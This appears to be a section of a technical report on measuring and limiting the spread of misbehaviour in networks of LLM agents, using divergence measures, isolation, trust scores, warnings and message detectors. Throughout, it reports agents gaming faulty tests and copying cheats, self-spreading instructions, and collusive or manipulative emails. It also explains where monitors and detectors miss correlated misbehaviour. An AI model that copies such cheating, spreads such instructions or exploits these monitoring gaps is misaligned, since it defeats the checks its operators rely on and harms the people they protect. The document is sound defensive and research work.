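The experiments with compromised hubs measured either how many agents ended up with a wrong answer or how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention. Using these measures requires knowing which outcome the attacker wanted. The operator of a live network usually doesn't know that, or even whether there is an attacker, but can still ask how far the agents' joint behaviour has moved from a stated baseline. Joint behaviour means the probabilities of everything the agents might do together, and its distance from the baseline is the network-level divergence.

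To keep the outcomes countable, the assessor can list forbidden acts and record which agents committed any of them in each run. With ten agents, each run gives a row of ten yes-or-no entries, and the joint behaviour is the probability of each possible row.

### Choosing the baseline

One way to measure divergence is to compare the network with the same agents working alone. In a comparison of this kind, Anthropic found that teams of agents reached less ethical but more effective solutions than single agents did. The comparison doesn't show why the team behaves differently. Its members may have influenced one another, or each may have seen too little of the job to recognise a problem.

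A second baseline is the same network with a sound agent in place of the compromised one. The difference in behaviour between the two networks is the damage due to the attack, but this works only in a test where the assessor chooses which agent to compromise. Removing the agent would change the network's size and shape, which can change its behaviour without any attack. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, fully connected populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he", while populations where each agent had four links settled on "he" in 95 per cent of runs. Only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair reversed like this, but nobody could have predicted which two.

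The third baseline is the intended policy, the operator's written rules. Of the three, only this one can show that a network is misaligned rather than just different. But the rules usually prohibit certain actions without specifying how often each permitted action should occur, so the assessor has to turn them into probabilities.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Let P be the network's joint behaviour now and Q the baseline. For each outcome x, the assessor takes the logarithm of how many times more likely x is under P than under Q. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of these logarithms, with each outcome weighted by how often it happens now:

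D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the divergence is 1 nat, each run multiplies the odds that the network is following P rather than Q by a geometric average of e, or about 2.7. Swapping P and Q usually gives a different number, so an assessor has to state which one is the baseline.

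Now suppose that the agents in the baseline act independently, so that Q(x) is the product of the agents' separate probabilities Q_i(x_i). Let P_i be agent i's behaviour now, ignoring all the others. Multiplying and dividing by the product of the P_i(x_i) inside the logarithm gives

ln [P(x) / Q(x)] = Σ_i ln [P_i(x_i) / Q_i(x_i)] + ln [P(x) / Π_i P_i(x_i)]

and averaging both sides over P gives

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i D(P_i‖Q_i) + C(P)

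The first term on the right adds up how far each agent has moved individually. The second, C(P), is the total correlation, which measures how far the joint behaviour is from what it would be if every agent kept its present habits but acted independently of the others. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) proves this equation for a baseline in which all agents behave alike, and the same steps work for a baseline in which they behave differently.

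Total correlation can also be written with entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which measures how uncertain an outcome is:

C(P) = Σ_i H(P_i) − H(P)

*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) explains it as how much we overestimate our uncertainty about the whole when we describe each part separately. It is zero if the agents are independent, and it grows as we can infer more about the other agents' behaviour from one agent's.

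### Ten agents that start misbehaving together

Suppose ten agents each commit a forbidden act in 10 per cent of runs, independently. Later, each agent still does so in 10 per cent of runs, but now they all do it in the same runs. An assessor who checks the agents one at a time will find no change, because every P_i equals Q_i, so all ten individual divergences are zero.

The entropy of a 10 per cent chance is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325 nats. Ten independent agents have a joint entropy of ten times that, but ten agents that always act alike have a joint entropy of only 0.325 nats, because any one agent's behaviour determines all the others'. The total correlation, and therefore the joint divergence, is the difference between the two, 10 × 0.325 − 0.325 = 9 × 0.325 = 2.93 nats.

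We can check this with the number of agents that misbehave in a run. In the baseline, nobody misbehaves in 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9 per cent of runs, and all ten do in one run in ten billion. The figures are now 90 per cent and 10 per cent, so the divergence is

0.9 ln (0.9 / 0.349) + 0.1 ln (0.1 / 10⁻¹⁰) = 0.853 + 2.072 = 2.93 nats (rounded)

The average would not reveal the change either, because it is one misbehaving agent per run both before and after. Someone who looked at only a few runs might even think the network had improved, since nine runs in ten now have no misbehaving agents.

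A large divergence doesn't have to mean harm, as a comparison with three other changes from the same baseline shows.

| What the ten agents do now | Average number misbehaving per run | Individual divergences, added up | Total correlation | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misbehave together in 10% of runs | 1 | 0 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Exactly one, chosen at random, misbehaves in every run | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
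| None ever misbehaves | 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Each misbehaves in 20% of runs, independently | 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |

The divergence is more than twice as large for the network whose agents have stopped misbehaving as for the one whose agents misbehave twice as often. KL divergence measures how much the behaviour differs but doesn't show whether it got better or worse, so the assessor also needs to know which outcomes became more common.

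Some published measures leave out the joint term. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calculates how far each agent's claims are from the truth and uses the list of results to describe the whole group. For the ten agents above, that list would be the same before and after the change.

### When the baseline gives an outcome no chance at all

An intended policy often gives a forbidden act a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite if any agent has any chance of committing it, so a network that breaks the rule once in a million runs gets the same score as one that breaks it every time.

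The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing P and Q with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)

M gives some probability to everything that can happen under either P or Q, so the JS divergence is always finite. It lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693) nats and is the same whether P or Q is the baseline. For the ten agents that started misbehaving together, the JS divergence from their earlier behaviour is 0.32 nats. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't split into a sum of individual divergences and total correlation.

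The JS divergence can also rate a network whose agents fail together as closer to the policy than one whose agents fail independently. If the policy is that no agent ever misbehaves, the divergence depends only on how often at least one agent does. The ten agents acting in step break the policy in 10 per cent of runs and score 0.036. The ten independent agents break it in 65 per cent of runs and score 0.31, although it is almost impossible for all of them to fail at once. An operator who fears simultaneous failures more than scattered ones should also report how many agents were involved.

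The other solution is to give the forbidden act a small tolerated probability and keep using KL divergence. The result then depends on the tolerance, so the assessor should fix it before looking at the data. For example, an agent that misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs adds 0.60 nats if the tolerance is one violation in 10,000 runs, and 1.06 nats if it is one in a million.

### Estimating divergence from a limited number of runs

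Ten yes-or-no agents have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible joint outcomes, and twenty have over a million. Most assessors will have far fewer runs than there are possible outcomes, which makes agents look more connected than they are. For example, ten independent agents that each misbehave half the time have a joint entropy of 10 ln 2 = 6.93 nats. But 100 runs can contain at most 100 different outcomes, so the entropy calculated from them can't be higher than ln 100 = 4.61 nats. The estimated total correlation would therefore be at least 2.3 nats, when the true figure is zero.

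A simpler approach is to compare a summary, such as the number of misbehaving agents, which has only eleven possible values. Summarising merges outcomes and can't create new differences, so the true divergence of a summary is never larger than that of the full behaviour, and it can be much smaller. For example, if the tester stops misbehaving and the finance agent starts misbehaving at the same rate, the count may not change.

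Looking at agents in pairs can also miss a connection. Suppose two agents each misbehave half the time, independently, and a third misbehaves only when exactly one of them does. Every pair is independent, yet the behaviour of any two agents determines that of the third, and the total correlation is 0.69 nats. A low figure for a summary is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. Small samples can still produce a high figure by chance, because the guarantee applies to true probabilities, not estimates.

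A permutation test can help show whether agents' behaviour is connected. The assessor shuffles each agent's results separately among the runs, which preserves the agent's rate of misbehaviour but removes any connection between agents within a run. If the real data have a higher total correlation than almost all of the shuffled versions, chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose all ten agents misbehaved in the same two of 20 runs and in no others. A shuffle would reproduce this pattern with a probability of (1/190)⁹, or about 3 in 10²¹. A test can therefore detect a connection with far fewer runs than it takes to measure its strength, though if joint failures occur in one run in ten, there is a 12 per cent chance that 20 runs would contain none.

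Shuffling can mislead if behaviour changes over time, a problem that *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines. If a software update makes all the agents worse halfway through, their failures will be correlated even if they never influence one another. Shuffling only among runs from the same period reduces the problem.

Comparing a network with a baseline requires many separate runs of both, because agents that have talked to one another are not independent observations. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) therefore counts each group as a single observation. In one scenario, it compares five groups whose agents had not talked to one another with eight whose agents had. Thirteen groups can be divided into eight and five in 1,287 ways, and the actual division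 gave a p-value of 0.0008, the lowest possible. With three groups on each side, the p-value could not have been below 0.10, however large the difference.

### Influence or a shared cause?

Correlation between agents' behaviour doesn't prove that they influenced one another. Suppose one task in ten is impossible, and the agents always cheat on impossible tasks but never on others. Ten agents that received the same task in each run would all cheat in the same 10 per cent of runs, even with no way to communicate, and their total correlation would be 2.93 nats. A shared model or prompt can have the same effect. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes independence as unlikely in practice because agents' training data and tools overlap.

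The best check is to run the same agents on the same tasks with the links cut and use their joint behaviour as the baseline. The divergence then no longer splits into individual divergences and total correlation, because the agents' behaviour in this baseline isn't independent, but the assessor can still compare the number of misbehaving agents with and without the links. With the impossible tasks, the linked and unlinked distributions would be identical, so the divergence would be zero.

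Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, built an experiment of this kind. Two of four agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's half to finish it. Nobody told the agents that others existed, and each had a scratch store that looked private but was shared. Both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. The researchers then gave every agent a private store without changing its instructions or tools, and the pair succeeded in none of 50 runs in either version. Success fell so far because the task was impossible without the other agent's half. Giving agents private stores would cause a smaller drop in misbehaviour that they can also think of alone.

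Logs of who read what would have been a poor substitute. In one run, two agents working on unrelated problems happened to save their results under the same name. One read the other's number, noted that it was wrong for its own problem and ignored it. The log records this as information passing between the agents, although the number had no effect on the answer.

Cutting the links can also change more than the assessor intends, because agents that don't talk to anyone write less. Zheng and colleagues gave eight copies of a Qwen model private briefs about a budget, had them discuss it in pairs for 30 rounds, and tested them before and after with a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. In each of two scenarios, the agents' answers changed more than those of copies that had the same briefs but no conversation, by about 0.92 points summed over five traits.

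But when a third set of copies wrote a similar amount of text alone, their answers also changed more than those of the silent copies, by 0.69 and 0.71 points. About three quarters of the shift therefore occurred without a partner, and the remaining quarter could be due to chance. If the researchers had compared only with the silent copies, they might have attributed the whole shift to social influence. The shift was also small, less than a fifth of a point per trait.

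If an operator can't cut the links between agents in a live system, statistics can help narrow down why the agents act alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, estimates how each agent responds to the state of the market, subtracts that response from the agent's actions, and correlates the remainders across agents. This removes the effect of a shared situation but not the effect of shared training.

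Transfer entropy measures how much agent Y's past helps to predict agent X's next action, beyond what X's own past already predicts. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends this to the meaning of written messages, so it could in principle apply to agents' conversations. But transfer entropy can't prove that Y influenced X. If the same outside instruction reaches Y an hour before X, Y's behaviour will predict X's even if the two never communicate.

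### What researchers have measured so far

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Let V_t be the group's error in round t and X_k,t the guess of agent k. One of Riedl's scores is

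S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is positive if the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain.

Pooled over 600 groups, the data gave very strong evidence that the score was higher than shuffled data would give. But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, which is no more than chance would produce. The score could therefore show that some groups were coordinating, but not which ones. Another of Riedl's measures changed markedly when agents were told to think about what the others might do, yet those groups were not significantly more successful than the rest.

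The score also measures copied misbehaviour poorly. Suppose the ten agents in our example act in step and never change from one round to the next. The group's state then carries 0.325 nats of information about the next round, but so does each agent's, and the score is 0.325 − 10 × 0.325 = −2.93. The most tightly connected group possible gets a strongly negative score because the same information is subtracted ten times. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) therefore treats negative scores as inconclusive. An assessor worried about copying should use total correlation instead.

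*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) compared agents alone with agents in groups, using the same two-word game as the convention experiments. The study measured which word each of four models preferred before any interaction, then simulated groups. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a model's preference, create one where it had none, or reverse it.

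Group size strongly affected the outcome. GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words in one pair, yet groups of three settled on the same word in 59.9 per cent of runs, groups of ten in 72 per cent and groups of 100 in 98.1 per cent. With another pair, Llama groups reversed the model's own preference only when they had at least six members. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A baseline measured on three agents may therefore be useless for a network of 100.

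Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment but say they do not mean misalignment with human values. The baseline also differs between papers. Flint and colleagues compare a group with what one agent prefers alone, while De Marzo and colleagues compare it with what the same group chooses from an even split, so a group can be misaligned by one definition and not by the other. Agents that have only agreed on a name can also have a high total correlation. If 24 agents always agree on one of two names, and choose each name half the time, their total correlation is 23 × ln 2 = 15.9 nats, more than five times that of our ten misbehaving agents.

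None of these studies validated its measure as a way to warn of outbreaks. Validation would require fixing a threshold in advance, applying it to networks with and without known outbreaks, and reporting how many outbreaks it caught, how early, and how often it gave false alarms. Riedl and Rosas rank prediction as the highest level of evidence and detecting a connection as the lowest. Riedl's experiments go beyond the lowest level because Riedl assigned instructions at random and could show that they changed how the groups coordinated.

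*Human Values Matter* (2026) looks for a different kind of warning in simulated communities of agents. Systems near a tipping point often recover more slowly from disturbances, so each state resembles the previous one more closely. The study doesn't establish that this sign would give an operator useful notice of spreading misbehaviour. For now, a jump in divergence is a good reason to read the transcripts, though the operator should expect some false alarms.

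### Harm that is already in the baseline

Divergence alone, whether low or high, does not prove that a network is safe or harmful. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents did business by email, and a classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs, although nobody had tried to provoke them. If a company took these runs as its baseline, a network that kept sending such emails at the same rate and in the same pattern would have zero divergence. The assessor should therefore check the baseline runs against the written rules before using them for comparison.

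## Limiting the spread and checking that the limits work

How far an operator can limit the spread depends on who else runs agents in the network. Reid and colleagues distinguish networks that one organisation governs, networks that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can change any link, file or instruction, but one whose agents work on the open internet can change only what its own agents read and do. Most of the limits in this section are meant for networks that one organisation governs.

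### Cutting links and separating stores

Limits on access work even if no agent notices that anything is wrong, so they are the natural place to start. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey attacks and defences by the boundary each attack first crosses. The five boundaries separate an agent from its user, its tools, the actions it carries out and other agents, and the whole system from the outside world. At the boundary between agents, they argue, an agent should treat a message as a limited contribution to its work and never as an unchecked command. Judging from many papers and not from a measurement, they suggest that dividing up memory, giving agents different privileges and monitoring the network may be more durable than filtering prompts.

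In a more direct test by Abrahamsson and colleagues, private stores ended all coordination between two agents. The experiment also shows that isolation can stop legitimate work.

The company with the shared notes file could limit the spread in two ways. At present, every agent can reach every other, which makes 30 connected pairs, counting each direction separately. If the company stops the support agent from writing to the file, 22 pairs remain, because the planner's team can still reach the support and finance agents through the researcher's entries. If it gives each system its own file, 14 remain, as in the design diagram. Either change keeps customers' emails from reaching the coder. Separate files also stop the researcher's mistakes from reaching the agent that pays refunds, but the support agent then loses findings it may need to answer customers.

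A narrower link may be enough. The developers could receive complaints through a form with fixed fields, such as the product, the date and an error code. A list of error codes has no room for an instruction to copy private records. However, somebody would have to decide in advance what the developers will need to know, and a field for general comments would bring back most of the original risk.

Operators should also limit changes to agents' standing instructions, because in the mind-virus experiments a harmful text spread far better once it was stored there. They can make the instruction file read-only and let agents keep their notes in a separate file.

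To check isolation, the operator can put a unique, meaningless string in one store and later search for it in stores that no permitted route from the first one reaches. If the string turns up there, isolation has failed. Jing and colleagues warn that damage is much harder to undo once agents share memory, so it also helps to keep dated copies of every store and a reliable record of who wrote each entry.

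### Protecting the hub

Links that agents need for their work have to stay, so the next question is which agents to protect. In the earlier example of a star with 11 agents and a transmission probability of 0.3, a compromised outer agent converted 1.11 others on average. Suppose the operator makes the hub harder to convert, so that its own probability falls to 0.1. The average becomes

0.1 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.37

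A compromised hub still converts 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 others, because its own resistance no longer matters. To reduce that number, the operator has to make the outer agents less likely to follow the hub.

| Where misbehaviour starts | No protection | Hub's probability cut to 0.1 | Outer agents' probability cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Outer agent | 1.11 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Random agent | 1.28 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

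Both figures are 0.61 because swapping the hub's probability of being converted with that of the outer agents doesn't change the average number of others converted from a randomly placed start. If the hub's probability is a and each outer agent's is b, that average is 10(a + b + 9ab)/11. Protecting the one hub therefore reduces the average as much as protecting all ten outer agents, as long as every agent is equally likely to be the source. If the hub is the source in more than one case in eleven, protecting the outer agents reduces the average more.

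To make a hub harder to convert, an operator can keep outside text away from it, give it evidence that the outer agents can't edit, or run it on a model that has resisted the relevant attacks in tests. A resistant model may cost more to run, and a hub that rejects more bad reports will probably reject more good ones too. The operator can measure the hub's probability of being converted by having an outer agent try to pass it something harmless over repeated runs, and if the hub accepts it in three runs out of ten, the protection isn't working.

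### Adjusting trust

An operator can also leave the links in place and change how much each agent's messages count. Abedini and colleagues tried this with their groups of agents answering multiple-choice questions. A central program scored each agent on questions with known answers, using the answer it gave before hearing from its peers. The program then displayed the score beside the agent's messages, with an instruction to follow high-scoring peers rather than the simple majority.

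In one version, the program set the scores after ten practice questions and then froze them. It squared each agent's accuracy to widen the gaps, so 80 per cent correct gave a score of 0.64. In the other, every agent started at 0.5 and the program updated the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over attackers at the hub, at an outer agent and in a fully connected network.

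| Model | No defence | Scores updated during the work | Scores fixed after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Fixed scores helped all five models. Updated scores helped four, but MiniMax agents were misled more often with them than with no defence.

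The Friedkin-Johnsen model would predict no benefit against a compromised hub, since the outer agents have no other source to shift their attention to. But GPT-5 mini averaged 0.02 over three positions, so its rate at the hub can't have been above about 0.07. Apparently, an agent that learns its only source is unreliable can fall back on its own answer, which the fixed weights in the Friedkin-Johnsen model don't allow for.

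These attackers were easy to identify because they defended a wrong answer to every question. Fixed scores also go out of date. When an agent did well on the practice questions and misbehaved only afterwards, attack success rates with fixed scores rose to between 0.46 and 0.95, because the program directed the others to follow that agent. Continuing to update the scores lowered the rates to between 0.08 and 0.36, which was still worse than no defence for three of the five models. An agent whose results on fresh questions no longer match its score is a warning sign.

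The main difficulty is finding questions with known answers. Programming tasks with hidden tests can provide such questions, but few negotiations or research projects can. The questions also need to resemble the agents' real work, because a good record in arithmetic is little evidence that an agent's advice on refunds is sound.

If no such questions exist, the operator can make all the agents harder to persuade, for example by tying their answers to a verified database or telling them to examine peers' claims before accepting them. Sound agents instructed to be more stubborn and persuasive were generally misled less often, though Ministral improved only modestly. Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn agents also find it harder to agree, and that a stubborn but less competent agent can pull the group towards its mistakes.

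In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, making agents more stubborn limits an attacker's influence but also leaves sound agents further from agreement. Suppose six fully connected agents have no attacker among them, and three start at 0 and three at 1. With a stubbornness of 0.2 and a peer-resistance of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the two groups settle 0.29 apart. Raising stubbornness to 0.5 leaves them 0.63 apart. The same change would cut a single attacker's share of each sound agent's view from 0.29 to 0.09. Raising stubbornness may be worthwhile when agents check one another's facts, but it is a poor choice when they have to combine different pieces of the answer.

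A single attacker also generally succeeded less often as the groups grew from four agents to eight, but adding agents could not fully make up for an attacker at the hub.

### Warnings between agents

Warnings take far fewer resources than trust scores, and Vaid found that they can work well if they arrive in time. In the networks of 256 agents, warnings about the faulty test from planted honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. The honest agents made up a quarter of each network, a larger share than most operators can count on.

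One or two warnings greatly reduced cheating in small teams. When the shared record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed its own method had almost no effect, with cheating at 53 of 84, compared with 54 without the message.

Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat. With the same warning in the chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

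This may also explain why a note in the record seemed useless. When an honest agent's note appeared above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note. But the record in that experiment marked the cheat as accepted, and even a chat message had little effect under those conditions, so the result doesn't show that agents heed messages and ignore notes.

Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. Honest agents should also be able to get an acceptance reversed, which the objectors in Google DeepMind's experiment could not do. Reversal is only a partial remedy, since most agents still copied a cheat after an audit had reversed its acceptance. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would work better.

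An operator can tell that warnings are failing if agents keep misbehaving after reading them. The main drawback of warnings is that an agent that heeds its peers may also abandon sound work when one of them wrongly objects to it.

### A standing warning against self-spreading instructions

An operator can also warn agents in advance. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to agents' standing instructions. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told the agents to refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. The first version the researchers generated, with no tuning, stopped the spread of all four harmful or unwanted actions they tested. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the compromised one to remove the spreading instruction from its own file.

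The researchers then searched for texts that would spread among warned agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 rounds of revision and more than 150 texts, they had found none that got past the first agent it reached. Occasionally an agent carried out the action but refused to pass the text on. The warning is therefore better at preventing an outbreak than at protecting the first agent, which matters if the action is deleting somebody's files. The search used a simple method on only one model, so the result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the warning always works.

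The warning works by describing a recognisable pattern, a request that agents are told to pass on. Copied cheating doesn't fit this pattern, and the warning would probably not have helped Vaid's agents, which copied code without being asked. Some requests that do fit may be legitimate, such as a message telling every agent to update a library and have its subagents do the same. Before relying on the warning, an operator should count how often warned agents refuse ordinary requests like this one.

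### Finding suspect agents from their messages

Once a network is running, an operator can check its messages for signs that agents have been attacked. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this using a graph of the agents and the messages between them. After each round of discussion, it converts the agents' texts into lists of numbers and feeds them to a graph neural network, a model that classifies each node partly by using information from its neighbours. The model estimates the probability that each agent has been attacked. G-Safeguard then removes the outgoing links of suspect agents for the next round, so they can still read other agents' messages but can't influence them.

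The results suggest that G-Safeguard stops most of the spread but does not undo what has already happened. In chains of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the attack success rate rose from 29 to 46 per cent over three rounds without the defence. With it, the rate after three rounds was 27.5 per cent. On a test of general knowledge, the defence lowered the rate by 12.5 to 33 percentage points in chains, depending on the model, and by 10 to 38.5 points in stars. On mathematics problems with GPT-4o, it changed the rate by less than one point, but the attack had not spread there to begin with.

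G-Safeguard learns from examples in which the attacked agents are labelled, and few operators have these for their own systems. *BlindGuard* (2025) and *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) avoid the need for labels by looking for agents that behave unusually compared with the rest. But unusual behaviour isn't always bad, and the one agent that objects to a popular shortcut may be the most unusual in the network.

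*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to all such methods. First, by the time an agent's output looks suspicious, the agent may already have leaked something that nobody can take back. Second, cutting off a suspected agent harms the work, especially if that agent is central. In a star network, removing the hub's outgoing links leaves every outer agent with no other agent's output to read.

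SAIGuard screens messages before agents act on them. It estimates how a message would change each agent's state and the state of the whole network, then compares the result with patterns learned from normal runs. It blocks suspicious messages from outside. If somebody has altered a message between two sound agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again. Shi and colleagues report that this makes attacks succeed less often while preserving the agents' performance.

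To show why the whole network needs monitoring, they attacked one of six agents through a tool. No agent's state changed by more than 3 per cent, but the combined state changed by 52 per cent. This fits the earlier example of the ten agents that began misbehaving together, but the 52 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If the combined state is a simple average, such small individual changes can produce a 52 per cent change only if the agents' states almost cancel out. The large percentage may then mean only that the combined state was small to begin with.

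The main drawback of running any detector is false alarms. SAIGuard raises an alarm when a score is more than k standard deviations above its usual level, which it estimates from medians so that a few extreme values don't distort it. If k is 3 and normal scores follow a bell curve, each score exceeds the limit by chance about once in 740 checks. A network of six agents has seven scores per message, one for each agent and one for the whole system, so 1,000 harmless messages would set off roughly nine alarms. Real scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve exactly, so the operator should count alarms on clean runs before letting the detector block anything. A detector may also be failing if it raises no alarms while other checks find misbehaviour, possibly because the runs it learned from already contained misbehaviour.

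Cutting an agent's links doesn't repair it. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once a sizeable share of a network is compromised, the operator may have to reset most of the compromised agents at once, or the instruction will spread back to the clean ones. At the 55 per cent transmission rate from their chain, a freshly reset agent that meets two compromised agents has an 80 per cent chance of picking up the instruction again. Adding the standing warning during the reset should lower that chance considerably.

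### Testing the limits by placing a marker

The experiments above used particular models, tasks and networks, so an operator needs to test each limit on its own system. It can do this by planting a harmless behaviour in a copy of the network and seeing how far it spreads.

One way to test the limits is to plant an agent that breaks a rule without doing damage, then see whether other agents copy it. For example, every agent's instructions could forbid writing to a certain empty folder that nothing else uses. The planted agent writes a file there in every round and mentions it in its messages. Any other agent that writes to the folder has broken a rule in its own instructions. This is a better test than planting a meaningless codeword, which would only show who reads whom, because agents have no reason to refuse to repeat it.

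The operator then runs the same set of tasks in four conditions:

1. No planted agent.
2. The planted agent is the hub.
3. The planted agent is an outer agent.
4. The planted agent is chosen at random.

All four are then repeated with only one limit switched on. Testing several limits together would show whether the combination works, but not which limits help enough to justify their drawbacks.

The runs without a planted agent show how many agents break the rule on their own, and the operator has to subtract that number from the other results. This matters because many of the early cheats in Vaid's networks can't have been copied from the planted cheater. The runs without a planted agent also give the cleanest measure of how much the limit interferes with the agents' normal work. The operator can compare how many tasks the agents finish, how long they take, and how many legitimate messages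 they refuse or the detector blocks, with and without the limit.

Tests need separate runs with the misaligned agent at the hub and at an outer position, because random placement rarely picks the hub. In a star of 11 agents, it would pick the hub in about one run in eleven, so the average result would mostly describe outer agents. Random placement is still useful for estimating how far misalignment spreads in an ordinary incident, particularly in a network with several hubs of different sizes.

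The operator can use the predictions in the earlier table to test whether protecting the hub works as intended. If it does, a marker planted at an outer agent should convert an average of 0.37 other agents instead of 1.11, while one planted at the hub should still convert about 3. If the number for the hub also falls, the change has affected the outer agents too, and the operator should find out how.

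Tests with few runs can easily mislead. When the source is an outer agent, at least one other agent is converted in 30 per cent of runs without the limit and 10 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the operator needs about 62 runs with the limit and 62 without. Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, as in any comparison between networks.

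To measure recovery, the operator removes the planted agent partway through each run and lets the others continue. If the others stop writing to the folder, the behaviour depended on the planted agent. If they carry on, they are either copying one another or following something in their files. The operator can tell which by starting fresh agents with copies of those files and no contact with the old agents. If the fresh agents write to the folder more often than agents in the runs without a plant, the files need cleaning as well.

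The results hold only for the network as it was during the test. A new model, a new shared store or one extra write permission can change the influence graph and the transmission probabilities, so the operator should repeat at least the hub and outer placements after each change.
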